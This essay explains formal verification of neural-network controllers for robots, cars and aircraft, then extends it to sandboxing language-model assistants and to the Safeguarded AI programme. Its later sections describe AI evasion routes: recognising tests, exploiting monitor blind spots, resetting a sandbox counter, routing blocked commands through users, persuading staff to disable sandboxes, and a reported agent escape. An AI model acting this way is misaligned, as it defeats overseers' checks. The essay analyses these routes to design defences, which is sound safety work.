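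The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. Take the wider corridor envelope, which allows any speed from 0 to 25 centimetres per second as long as *d* ≥ 0.22*v*. The single ReLU gives two cases:

- If *d* is at least 6.25 centimetres, the ReLU outputs 0 and the speed is 25. The robot needs 5.5 centimetres and has more.
- If *d* is smaller, the speed is 4*d*. The robot needs 0.22 × 4*d* = 0.88*d*, which is never more than *d*.

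The network therefore passes at every distance. If the 4 were a 5, it would fail, because at 3 centimetres it would choose a speed of 15 and travel 3.3 centimetres before its next decision.

A narrow envelope can make a safe network fail verification. The original corridor envelope requires the robot to stop when the obstacle is less than 5.5 centimetres away, so even the first network would fail, because it drives at 16 centimetres per second when the obstacle is 4 centimetres away.

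If the network passes in every state, the machine is safe for unlimited time, because the network takes only actions that the envelope allows, and the KeYmaera X proof covers those. The network verifier does not need to analyse motion or time. To prove this in dL, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a hybrid program with exactly the same behaviour and show that the envelope permits everything this program does.

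Networks are unreliable outside the range of inputs they were trained on, so VerSAILLE lets engineers limit the proof to a stated range. It adds a test to the plant that discards every run that leaves this range. In the cruise-control study, the range ended at a gap of 100. If the car falls further behind, the proof no longer covers the trip, and an engineer would need a separate check to notice.

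### Why most network verifiers cannot answer the question

A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces. Verifiers use this, and most accept only linear conditions in a fixed, simple form. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the invariant and the monitor of nearly any vehicle contain squared terms. They also combine their conditions through many nested "and"s and "or"s.

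Replacing the squares with straight lines can make a verifier report false violations. Suppose a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and closes in at speed *w*, so the invariant requires a gap of at least *w*²/10. The line 10*w* − 25 touches *w*² at *w* = 5 and lies below it everywhere else. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the line gives 75 where the square gives 100, so the linear version allows gaps from 7.5 metres although the invariant requires 10. If the network accelerates at a gap of 8 metres, a linear verifier reports a violation in a state that a safe car never reaches.

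Teuber and colleagues built a verifier, NCubeV, that removes such false reports in four steps:

1. It encloses each polynomial between straight-line pieces above and below.
2. It divides the possible inputs into regions and collects all the unsafe outputs for each region.
3. It passes each region to an existing linear verifier, which returns every part of the region where the output looks unsafe.
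4. On each of these parts the network is a single linear function. NCubeV substitutes that function for the network and has an arithmetic solver check the original polynomial condition.

The solver in the last step handles only as many unknowns as the network has inputs, which is two for cruise control. In theory, the method finds a violation if and only if one exists. The second step also greatly reduces the number of cases to check. For one of the aircraft networks described below, expanding the condition naively could produce up to 39 trillion cases, while NCubeV needed about 19,000 queries.

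Teuber and colleagues gave the same cruise-control condition, with the network written out as a formula, to six general arithmetic solvers. None settled it within 12 hours, whereas NCubeV took at most about two minutes.

### Cars, airships and aircraft

Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise-control networks, one with 128 ReLUs and one with 256. The larger network produced unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and simulations from those states ended in crashes. They then trained it further, starting about 13% of the runs in the unsafe regions that NCubeV had listed. After two rounds of this, NCubeV proved the network safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 and low relative speeds, where an emergency brake can take over. The proof took 124 seconds.

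They also ran four tools that analyse a network together with the car's motion over a limited time. On 0.009% of the states that NCubeV had covered, only one tool reached a result. It took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving.

Test runs can miss unsafe behavior in a neural network. One network, trained for 1.4 million steps to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, flew 30,000 steps without a crash. The verifier NCubeV then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, including 72 regions with confirmed violations. The training wind was uniformly random, and such wind almost never produces the gust sequences that expose the flaw.

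The largest study is of networks that advise pilots how to avoid near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Each network has 270 ReLUs and chooses among nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at least 1,500 feet per minute". The previous advisory determines which network is used. Teuber and colleagues used an envelope that others had already proved safe in dL for the avoidance system ACAS X, and they assumed that the other aircraft flies level.

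| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Unsafe regions | First violation found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none | – |
| Descend, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
| Strengthen climb, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
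| Strengthen descent, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

In one violation, the network's advice to the pilot changed from climb to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The proof for "do not climb" succeeded only because NCubeV's final step is exact, as the straight-line version produced false violations.

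The two "safe" results do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict", so they do not rule out that either network wrongly reports no danger. When Teuber and colleagues let the other aircraft climb or descend, a partial search found violations for these two networks as well.

### A highway network that passed its tests

The highway study by Prebet and colleagues uses a monitor in all three ways on the same problem. Its condition on stopping distances applies when the other car is ahead. When the other car is behind, the fallback is to accelerate, and the proof uses a frame of reference moving at the speed limit. In that frame both cars move backwards and reaching the speed limit counts as stopping, so the argument about stopping distances still applies. For the networks, they studied only the case with the other car ahead.

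The envelope limits the car's acceleration, but the network outputs three scores, for braking, holding speed and accelerating, and the highest score wins. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second controller model that uses these scores and proved in KeYmaera X that it allows only what the first one allows. They also removed quantities that the network does not observe, such as the other car's acceleration, and proved that the shorter condition is equivalent to the original.

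In the earlier example of two cars at 30 metres per second, the invariant requires a gap of more than 75 metres plus a car length. If the network decides once a second, the 75 metres rises to 105 for holding speed until the next decision and to 138 for accelerating at 3 metres per second squared. At 110 metres the network may brake or hold speed, and it would be a violation if "accelerate" had the highest score in even one state with that gap and those speeds.

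The first network was trained in the simulator's default traffic, and NCubeV found 14,917 unsafe regions. The second network was smaller, with two layers of 16 ReLUs, and Prebet and colleagues trained it in more dangerous situations. They started 80% of the runs in states that satisfy the invariant and gave each car a 15% chance per control round of starting an emergency stop. They also assumed that the network's car could always brake at full strength.

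| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the condition | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Verification time | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Unsafe regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Simulated crashes from these regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Simulated crashes from these regions, front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 sampled runs with a braking front car | 996 | 0 |

The simulated crashes from the unsafe regions show that the violations were real. Braking could have prevented all 538 of the first network's crashes in default traffic. The crash counts are not crash rates, because the simulations started in states that NCubeV had identified as dangerous.

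The second network did not crash in 1,000 runs. By the calculation Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, that record is compatible with a crash probability of 0.3% per run, and NCubeV found thousands of states from which the network did crash.

For more than two cars, the condition also assumes that each car drives faster than the one behind it. So even a network that met the condition would not be proved safe in a queue that is braking from the front.

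### What monitoring and shielding achieved

Prebet and colleagues then ran the first network with two versions of a monitor. One replaced every rejected action with the fallback, as VeriPhy does, although they wrote it in Python without VeriPhy's compilation proofs. The other followed justified speculative control (JSC) and chose the permitted action that the network rated highest.

In 1,000 runs where the front car braked hard and the network-controlled car's brakes were at their weakest, the network alone crashed in 99.6% of runs and earned an average reward of 5.44. Neither monitored version crashed, and both earned an average reward of 16.47.

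The sandbox and the shield earned equal rewards but behaved differently. Suppose that at 110 metres the network rates accelerating at 50%, holding speed at 40% and braking at 10%. The sandbox rejects "accelerate" and brakes, while the shield holds speed. In the experiment, the shield held speed in 6.3% of time steps and the sandbox never did. The equal rewards suggest that this difference hardly mattered here, but the reward measures only what the simulator's designers chose to count.

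The results also depended on features of the simulator other than the meaning of "brake". Its default traffic follows a formula developed to study congestion, so cars rarely brake hard and the network rarely learned how to respond when one did. The simulator let the network brake at full strength, while the specification allowed for weaker brakes. The simulator also sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range, which would have switched off the shield, so Prebet and colleagues loosened the shield's check.

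The simulator also moves cars in small time steps. In 181 default-traffic cases and 40 hard-braking cases, the second network's car crashed even when it braked immediately, which contradicts the KeYmaera X proof. With a finer time step, these crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes that the network itself had caused remained.

Prebet and colleagues treated the written specification as correct throughout, though they acknowledge that in practice the error may be in the model. They conclude that the simulator is not reliable enough for training a safe network. That seems right, but it also limits what their positive results show, because the monitored runs used the same simulator.

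### Replace the action, restrict the choice, or prove the network

| | Replace a bad action (VeriPhy) | Restrict the choice (JSC) | Prove the network (VerSAILLE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | holds for any controller, while the motion passes the plant monitor | holds for any learner, during and after training, while the model fits | holds for one fixed network, in a stated range of inputs, while the model fits |
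| Cost | one formula per cycle | one formula per possible action per cycle, plus the model monitor | minutes to hours once per network, no controller monitor afterwards |
| Freedom for the learner | may propose anything, but a rejected proposal becomes the fallback | may choose any permitted action | may learn any policy, but a single unsafe choice fails the proof |
| Fallback | always needed | at least one action must pass in every state | not needed if the proof succeeds |

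The monitor runs fast enough that speed is rarely a reason to avoid it. Prebet and colleagues think a proof is mainly useful for finding unsafe behaviour that a simulator never triggers, for machines without an obvious fallback, and for machines whose actions form a continuous range, where a shield cannot test every action.

A proof also makes the network part of the trusted base, which a sandbox avoids. With VerSAILLE, the safety claim depends on the network verifier, its solvers, and the software that computes the network's output. The proof does not detect brake failures or moving obstacles, so a machine with a verified network still needs a monitor for its physical motion.

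The methods combine well because engineers can use NCubeV's list of unsafe regions to see where a fallback has to take over. The retrained cruise-control network, for example, needed its emergency brake only at very small gaps.

### Joining the two halves of the proof

VerSAILLE relies on a proof in KeYmaera X and a separate result from NCubeV, and Teuber and colleagues combined the two on paper. No program checked that both tools used the same condition, and mistakes are easy to make here. For example, the highway networks receive positions and speeds divided by fixed scaling factors, and a wrong factor in one of the two formulas would make the proof apply to a different network.

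*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a language called Vehicle, in which engineers write the condition on the network only once. Vehicle translates it into a training objective, queries for the network verifier Marabou, and definitions for any of four theorem provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. The engineer proves in the theorem prover that the machine is safe with any function that meets the condition, and Marabou verifies that the trained network meets it.

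Their running example is a car in a crosswind. In each step the wind *w* changes by at most 1, and the car's sideways position changes from *p* to *p*′ = *p* + *v* + *w*′, where *v* is its sideways speed and *w*′ is the new wind. The network then adds a correction *c* to the speed. It sees only the old and new position readings *s* and *s*′, which can be wrong by 0.25. The condition on the network is

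|*c* + 2*s*′ − *s*| < 1.25

whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

This condition is enough to keep the car within 3 units of the middle of the road forever. The invariant is |*p* + *v* + *w*| < 2. Since the wind changes by at most 1, the next position satisfies |*p*′| < 3, so the next reading lies in the range that the condition covers. After the correction, the new value of the sum is 2*p*′ − *p* + *c*. With perfect readings and *c* = *s* − 2*s*′, it would be zero. Sensor errors add at most 0.75, and the network's deviation from that formula adds less than 1.25, so the sum stays below 2 in absolute value. Daggitt and colleagues proved safety for unlimited time in all four provers.

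The second example is a device that doses an antibiotic. The network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and must choose a dose whose peak, added to the current concentration, stays below a safe limit. The Rocq proof, roughly 1,200 lines long, assumes that doses are far enough apart for earlier ones to be declining when the next arrives. Marabou verified a network with layers of 128 and 64 units. The study used simulated data and a simple model that treats the body as a single volume of blood, so it demonstrates the method rather than a usable device.

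Vehicle closes the gap between the two formulas, but the provers do not check Marabou's result. In Agda, Rocq and Imandra, the result about the network enters as an axiom, and in Isabelle/HOL as an assumption. A bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could therefore produce a false theorem. Some network verifiers can now output proofs that a theorem prover can check, and Daggitt and colleagues expect to connect them later.

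The Vehicle tool also can't yet handle most of the vehicles discussed here. Engineers can write conditions with squared terms in Vehicle, but NCubeV does not support the current version of the standard format that Vehicle uses to communicate with verifiers. For the dosing device, Daggitt and colleagues replaced the exponential terms with fixed numerical bounds and proved in Rocq that the bounds were correct.

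### Networks that run in floating point

These proofs all treat the network as a function on real numbers. A processor computes with rounded numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, and 1 when the subtraction comes first. The same happens in single precision with 2²⁴.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that this can defeat verification altogether. They built networks that use such sums to detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in a particular environment. The verifiers they tested correctly analysed the networks over the real numbers, and so missed this change. More careful rounding inside the verifier does not help, because the verifier would still be analysing a different function from the one that runs.

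These networks were sabotaged, and a normally trained network will usually differ only slightly from its ideal version. But even a slight difference can be unsafe where the network has no margin. In the corridor example, the network drives at 4*d* when it is a distance *d* from the obstacle, and 4.54*d* would still be safe. At 4 centimetres, it could drive 2 centimetres per second faster without harm. At a hundredth of a centimetre, the margin is only about 0.005 centimetres per second, and at zero there is none. A proof that allows for a fixed error in the output would reject this network, so engineers would have to train it to stop a little earlier.

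Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, build such errors into the dL proof. They describe the machine as a game in which one player chooses the control actions and the other disturbs the measurements, the commands and the network's arithmetic within given limits. Safety has to hold whatever the second player does. The proof still depends on showing that the real errors stay within those limits. This is easier with fixed-point numbers, whose rounding error has a known bound, and Szász and colleagues mention them as a promising alternative. Small embedded processors often use fixed-point numbers anyway, as *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* points out, while current safety verification assumes real numbers.

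A sandbox avoids most of this problem. VeriPhy checks the number the network produced, regardless of how the network computed it, and uses interval arithmetic only for its own short calculation.

### Size and retraining

The aircraft networks with 270 ReLUs are the largest that Teuber and colleagues verified. Earlier work on safety for unlimited time had handled networks with fewer than about 30 units in similar settings. Other verifiers handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they check only a tiny neighbourhood around one input, for instance to show that small changes to a picture do not change its label, whereas a safety proof has to cover every state in the invariant. In the worst case, NCubeV's running time doubles with every additional ReLU.

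Verification time depends on more than network size. The second highway network had 32 ReLUs and took 1.9 hours, while a cruise-control network with 256 took 87 seconds. The highway network received data on up to five cars, whereas the cruise-control network received only two numbers. Listing thousands of violations also takes longer than confirming that there are none. The two safe aircraft networks each took about 20 minutes, and the unsafe ones took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours.

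Retraining changes the weights, so a proof for the old network does not apply to the new one. Engineers can keep the KeYmaera X proof and the condition derived from it, but they have to run the network verifier again. Vehicle helps enforce this in Agda and Rocq by storing a fingerprint of the verified network file and comparing it with the current file whenever the prover checks the proof.

Repeating a two-minute or five-hour analysis is reasonable for a car maker that releases a new network every few months, but not for an agent that keeps learning while it drives. If the agent updates its weights once a second, they would change 47 times during even NCubeV's fastest cruise-control run, which takes 47 seconds. Such an agent has to keep its monitor on.

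## What does this show about verifying learning agents in general?

An agent that keeps learning must keep its monitor running, but the monitor does not need a new proof when the agent changes, because the proof is about the agent's surroundings. People now want guarantees for other learning agents too, especially assistants built on language models, which run programs, send emails and talk to customers. The method can protect such an assistant only where the method's conditions hold, and an assistant working in an office meets fewer of them than a car keeping to its lane.

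### One theorem for every controller

VeriPhy's theorem holds for any number the controller returns, so, as Bohrer and colleagues point out, engineers can write the controller however they like, even in a language not designed for verification. The theorem also covers a controller that is trying to crash the robot. Testing gives no such assurance, because a program that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. A sandbox checks every command, so recognising tests does not help the program get around it.

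A hostile controller makes the theorem's assumptions riskier. With an ordinary controller, if the corridor robot's laser misses the obstacle, the robot crashes only if it happens to be close. A hostile controller with its own camera could learn which surfaces the laser misses and drive at them. Training could have the same effect without hostility if an agent happened to earn more reward where its monitor can't detect hazards. Engineers who judge an assumption by its average failure rate may therefore underestimate the danger.

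A hostile controller can also do any harm that the safety condition doesn't rule out, such as parking the robot in front of a fire exit.

### Six conditions and an office assistant

Suppose a company uses a language-model assistant to pay invoices, edit files and answer customers. The method's conditions carry over to these tasks to different degrees.

| Condition | Corridor robot | Assistant acting on computers | Assistant dealing with people |
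|---|---|---|---|
| A few numbers describe the state | distance, speed, time | partly | no |
| Equations describe how the world responds | *d*′ = −*v* | partly | no |
| Harm is a region of states | *d* < 0 | partly | rarely |
| Every effect passes through a checked action | the speed command | partly | no |
| A safe fallback exists | stop | usually | partly |
| The learner cannot reach the checker | assumed | partly | no |

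**A state of a few numbers.** The state that Fulton and Platzer let their agent read has only a few variables. A company's computers hold vastly more data than that, but a proof needs only the part that matters for safety. For payments, that part can be very small. Let *s* be the total the assistant has paid today and *L* the daily limit. The sandbox approves a payment of *a* only if the payee is on a list of approved suppliers, *a* ≥ 0 and

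*s* + *a* ≤ *L*.

The checker approves a payment *a* only if *s* + *a* ≤ *L*, where *s* is the total already paid that day and *L* is the daily limit. It then adds *a* to *s*. With a limit of £1,000 and £850 already paid, an invoice for £200 fails the test and one for £120 passes. The condition *s* ≤ *L* holds in the morning and every approved payment preserves it, so it holds all day. The proof has the same structure as the corridor proof, but without motion, and it applies to any language model.

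A short list of numbers cannot describe a customer in a conversation. A proof that the conversation does no harm would need variables for what the customer believes and wants, and the sandbox cannot measure those. Asking the customer is unreliable, because someone the assistant has misled may well report being satisfied.

A proof about an agent's actions needs a model of how the world responds to them. A processor follows its instructions exactly, so in this respect a computer is easier to model than a car. But the assistant also deals with other companies' servers and with software whose behaviour nobody has written down. For these, the model can allow any response. This doesn't weaken the payment proof, because the sandbox counts every payment as if it had gone through. The total stays within the limit whether the bank carries out a payment, delays it or refuses it.

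This works because the limit depends only on what the assistant sends. When the danger lies in the response to an action, a model that allows any response is useless. If the obstacle could move at any speed, no action by the corridor robot would be safe, so the proof needs a bound on that speed, which can come from physics. Nobody knows a comparable bound on what a persuasive message might lead its reader to do, so a model would have to either forbid every message or rely on a guess about psychology.

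A sandbox can prevent harms that are conditions on a state, such as "the daily total exceeds the limit" or "this folder is empty." Leaks are harder to define because they involve a comparison between two runs, while the box formula describes each run separately. An email leaks a salary if it would have been different with a different salary. Reading the email may not reveal this, since the assistant could encode the salary in its choice of words.

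A rule that works for every learner has to be cruder. For example, the sandbox could set a flag when the assistant opens the salary file, and then block all outgoing messages. This prevents leaks by email, but it also stops the assistant from sending an answer to a question about the file.

Whether an assistant's advice causes harm often depends on facts that neither the assistant nor the sandbox has. Advice to stop taking a medicine may be right for one patient and fatal for another, and the consequences may take weeks to appear. A rule such as "never mention a dose" can be checked, but it blocks good advice and lets through bad advice that contains no dose.

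**Every effect passes through a check.** The corridor robot acts on the world through one number, its speed. An assistant's action is often a whole program, and no method can work out in advance what every possible program will do. The sandbox can check each operation, such as writing a file or opening a connection, while the program runs. These checks are enough if the program can affect the world only through the operations they cover.

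An AI assistant can get around a sandbox by acting through people. If the sandbox blocks a command, the assistant can ask the user to paste the same command into another window. A sandbox that checks only the assistant's own operations will record only a chat message.

For an agent that works on a computer, the safe fallback is usually to do nothing, which is easier than stopping a car. For example, an unpaid invoice can wait until tomorrow. But doing nothing can be dangerous in the middle of a task, such as when the agent has moved only half of a company's records to a new system. Databases solve this by grouping steps into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all, but a sent email can't be undone like this. In conversation, silence is often harmless, but not when a customer has just mentioned chest pains. The agent could then hand over to a person, if one is available.

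VeriPhy assumes isolation, which a network that returns a speed could break only through a bug. An office assistant, however, has tools for changing files and running programs, perhaps on the same computer as its sandbox. If it could reset *s* to 0, it could spend the daily limit repeatedly. Isolation can fail in practice. OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 describes agents that got out of a test environment and attacked another company.

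Isolation can be proved to some extent. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, cites seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which keeps programs apart) with a formal proof. seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such a proof depends on the hardware working as modelled and the system being configured correctly. It also cannot stop an assistant from persuading an employee to switch the sandbox off.

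### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Ammann and a group of other researchers proposed building powerful AI systems on a similar plan, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification in that model

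For the corridor robot, these are the hybrid program, the condition *d* ≥ 0 and KeYmaera X. The proposal also includes a check during operation that observations still fit the model, and a trusted backup system for when they don't. In her essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann argues that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate safety, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do, and that testing alone is not enough.

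Ammann argues that a model of the world need not be exact, in reply to the most common objection, that nobody can write a good enough one. A model that specifies only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees is accurate whether the real temperature is 20 or 45, and it can still support a proof that nothing overheats. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation. The vehicle proofs support her argument, since the proof for the car with weak brakes needs only a lower bound on its braking force.

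Ammann's critics doubt that such models exist for the systems that cause the most concern. A commenter on her essay, evidently Zac Hatfield-Dodds, one of the two critics she mainly answers, calls the claim "risible". A bound can always be made wide enough to be true, but it may then be too wide to prove anything useful. He also complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, and about current AI systems when asked why it matters. This is a fair criticism of the essay, whose examples of existing uses are passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles, where engineers can measure the state and physics limits how fast it changes.

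Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitoring a system while it runs, but thinks it would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. ModelPlex shows why a guarantee can depend on monitoring, since its guarantee holds only while the monitor's checks pass. But people who hear "guaranteed" probably do not expect this condition. Another commenter, who works on the approach, calls the name a misnomer for that reason and regards the method as one layer of protection among several. He says the proofs limit the remaining errors to those caused by differences between the world and the model or between the world and the specification.

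Dickson, the other critic Ammann mainly answers, thinks most advocates expect proofs of a 0% failure rate for complex software in the physical world. Agustín Martinez Suñe, now a technical lead on the British programme, replied that a specification can itself contain probabilities, so the verifier proves an upper limit on the risk. The adaptive shield for trains has such a guarantee, but it depends on knowing the sensor noise, and for many harms nobody has comparable data.

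Ammann remarks that the approach is meant for systems that might exploit human psychology, and one commenter asks how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology. He also asks what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if AI were used only for tasks that can be verified. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, describes a version of that restriction. The AI receives a formal problem and returns a solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. A gatekeeper, a small program between the AI and the world, checks the proof and blocks the solution if the proof fails. The gatekeeper can stay simple because checking a proof takes much less computation than finding one. Such a system has little opportunity to manipulate anybody, but it could not do the office assistant's job of answering customers.

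Omohundro applies the same idea to biology. He suggests that a biosafety board could draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and the gatekeeper on a synthesis machine would only have to check whether a request is on the list. This is his answer to critics who doubted that a program could determine which sequences are dangerous. The company's list of approved suppliers works the same way. The gatekeeper needs no model of biology, but the board has to judge every sequence, and a researcher who wants a new one has to wait for its approval. The machine must also resist physical tampering, which Omohundro regards as a separate design problem.

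Omohundro also argues that complex systems without a proof are very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will find and exploit their flaws. If so, we badly need proofs, but this doesn't show that they are possible. Judged by the six conditions, the gatekeeper suits narrow channels such as payments or synthesis machines, but the critics are right about open-ended conversation.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme has done

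The largest practical test of these ideas is the British programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body. The programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives its budget as £59 million. When Dalrymple started it in 2024, he planned three strands: mathematical tools, AI systems trained to use them, and applications. The applications were meant to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

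In April 2025 ARIA funded nine teams for the applications strand, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the Oxford projects set out to use PRISM, a tool for verifying probabilistic models, to check AI systems that analyse business processes. Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those supply chains.

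The programme then changed direction twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, Dalrymple explains why he cancelled the strand for training AI systems. Each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, so he thought models would soon have the necessary abilities without his funding. Shortly before applications closed, he had come to think he would probably select no team. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million to the mathematical tools.

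In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The existing projects continue to their scheduled end. Ammann, who became director when Dalrymple became an adviser, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals justifies the choice on the grounds that defenders have to secure every entry point, while an attacker needs only one chain of weaknesses. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an ARIA article about the call, announced £20 million for projects that run in eight-week sprints. ARIA has since put the total at £22 million for eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

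Cybersecurity is a sensible place to seek early results, because software is exact, digital and already written in a formal language. A project that confines AI agents could also provide the isolation that VeriPhy had to assume. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and does not report that modelling physical systems proved too hard, so the change is not evidence for the critics, though it does delay an answer to them. Hatfield-Dodds had asked for a demonstration, and a defender of the approach replied that ARIA's projects would provide tests. The second round of cyber-physical projects would have been among the most relevant. Ammann still hopes to reach cyber-physical systems as the tools mature, using a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, which is essentially VeriPhy's design. The programme ends in late 2027.

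### When machines write the proofs

Ammann's plan relies on AI greatly reducing the effort of producing proofs. In seL4 and similar projects, proof effort grew steeply with system size, which limited formal verification to small components. Language models can now find proofs for hybrid systems that KeYmaera X's own automation cannot. Dalrymple expects proof checkers to help train such models too. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to pass only those tests, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

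If proofs took less work, some of the obstacles that Platzer's group met would disappear. Engineers could prove a wider control envelope safe instead of only the simplest one, and repeat the proof whenever the model changes. They could also use more detailed models of friction, steering or sensor error. Hatfield-Dodds's objection would then be weaker for machines, where a tighter model is often possible but too laborious to verify.

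No number of proofs can establish that a road is dry or that a customer will read a message as intended. Ammann acknowledges that as the number of proofs grows, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and check. Her programme therefore funds tools that search for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These tools could catch some errors early, such as the two meanings of "brake" in the highway study.

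Even if the specification is right, a regulator who receives a proof needs some assurance that the proof applies to the system in use, which Ammann lists as an open problem. She also leaves open how far people can rely on the AI systems that help write the models and specifications. A proof checker catches a faulty proof from an unreliable AI system, but not a faulty specification.

Suppose an AI system writes the payment rule and its proof but leaves out the condition *a* ≥ 0. The assistant pays £1,000, then submits a payment of −£500, which the bank rejects but the sandbox subtracts from the total. The assistant can then pay another £500, so the company has paid £1,500 against a daily limit of £1,000. The proof is still correct, because *s* never exceeds *L*. To find the mistake, somebody has to check what the bank does with a negative payment.
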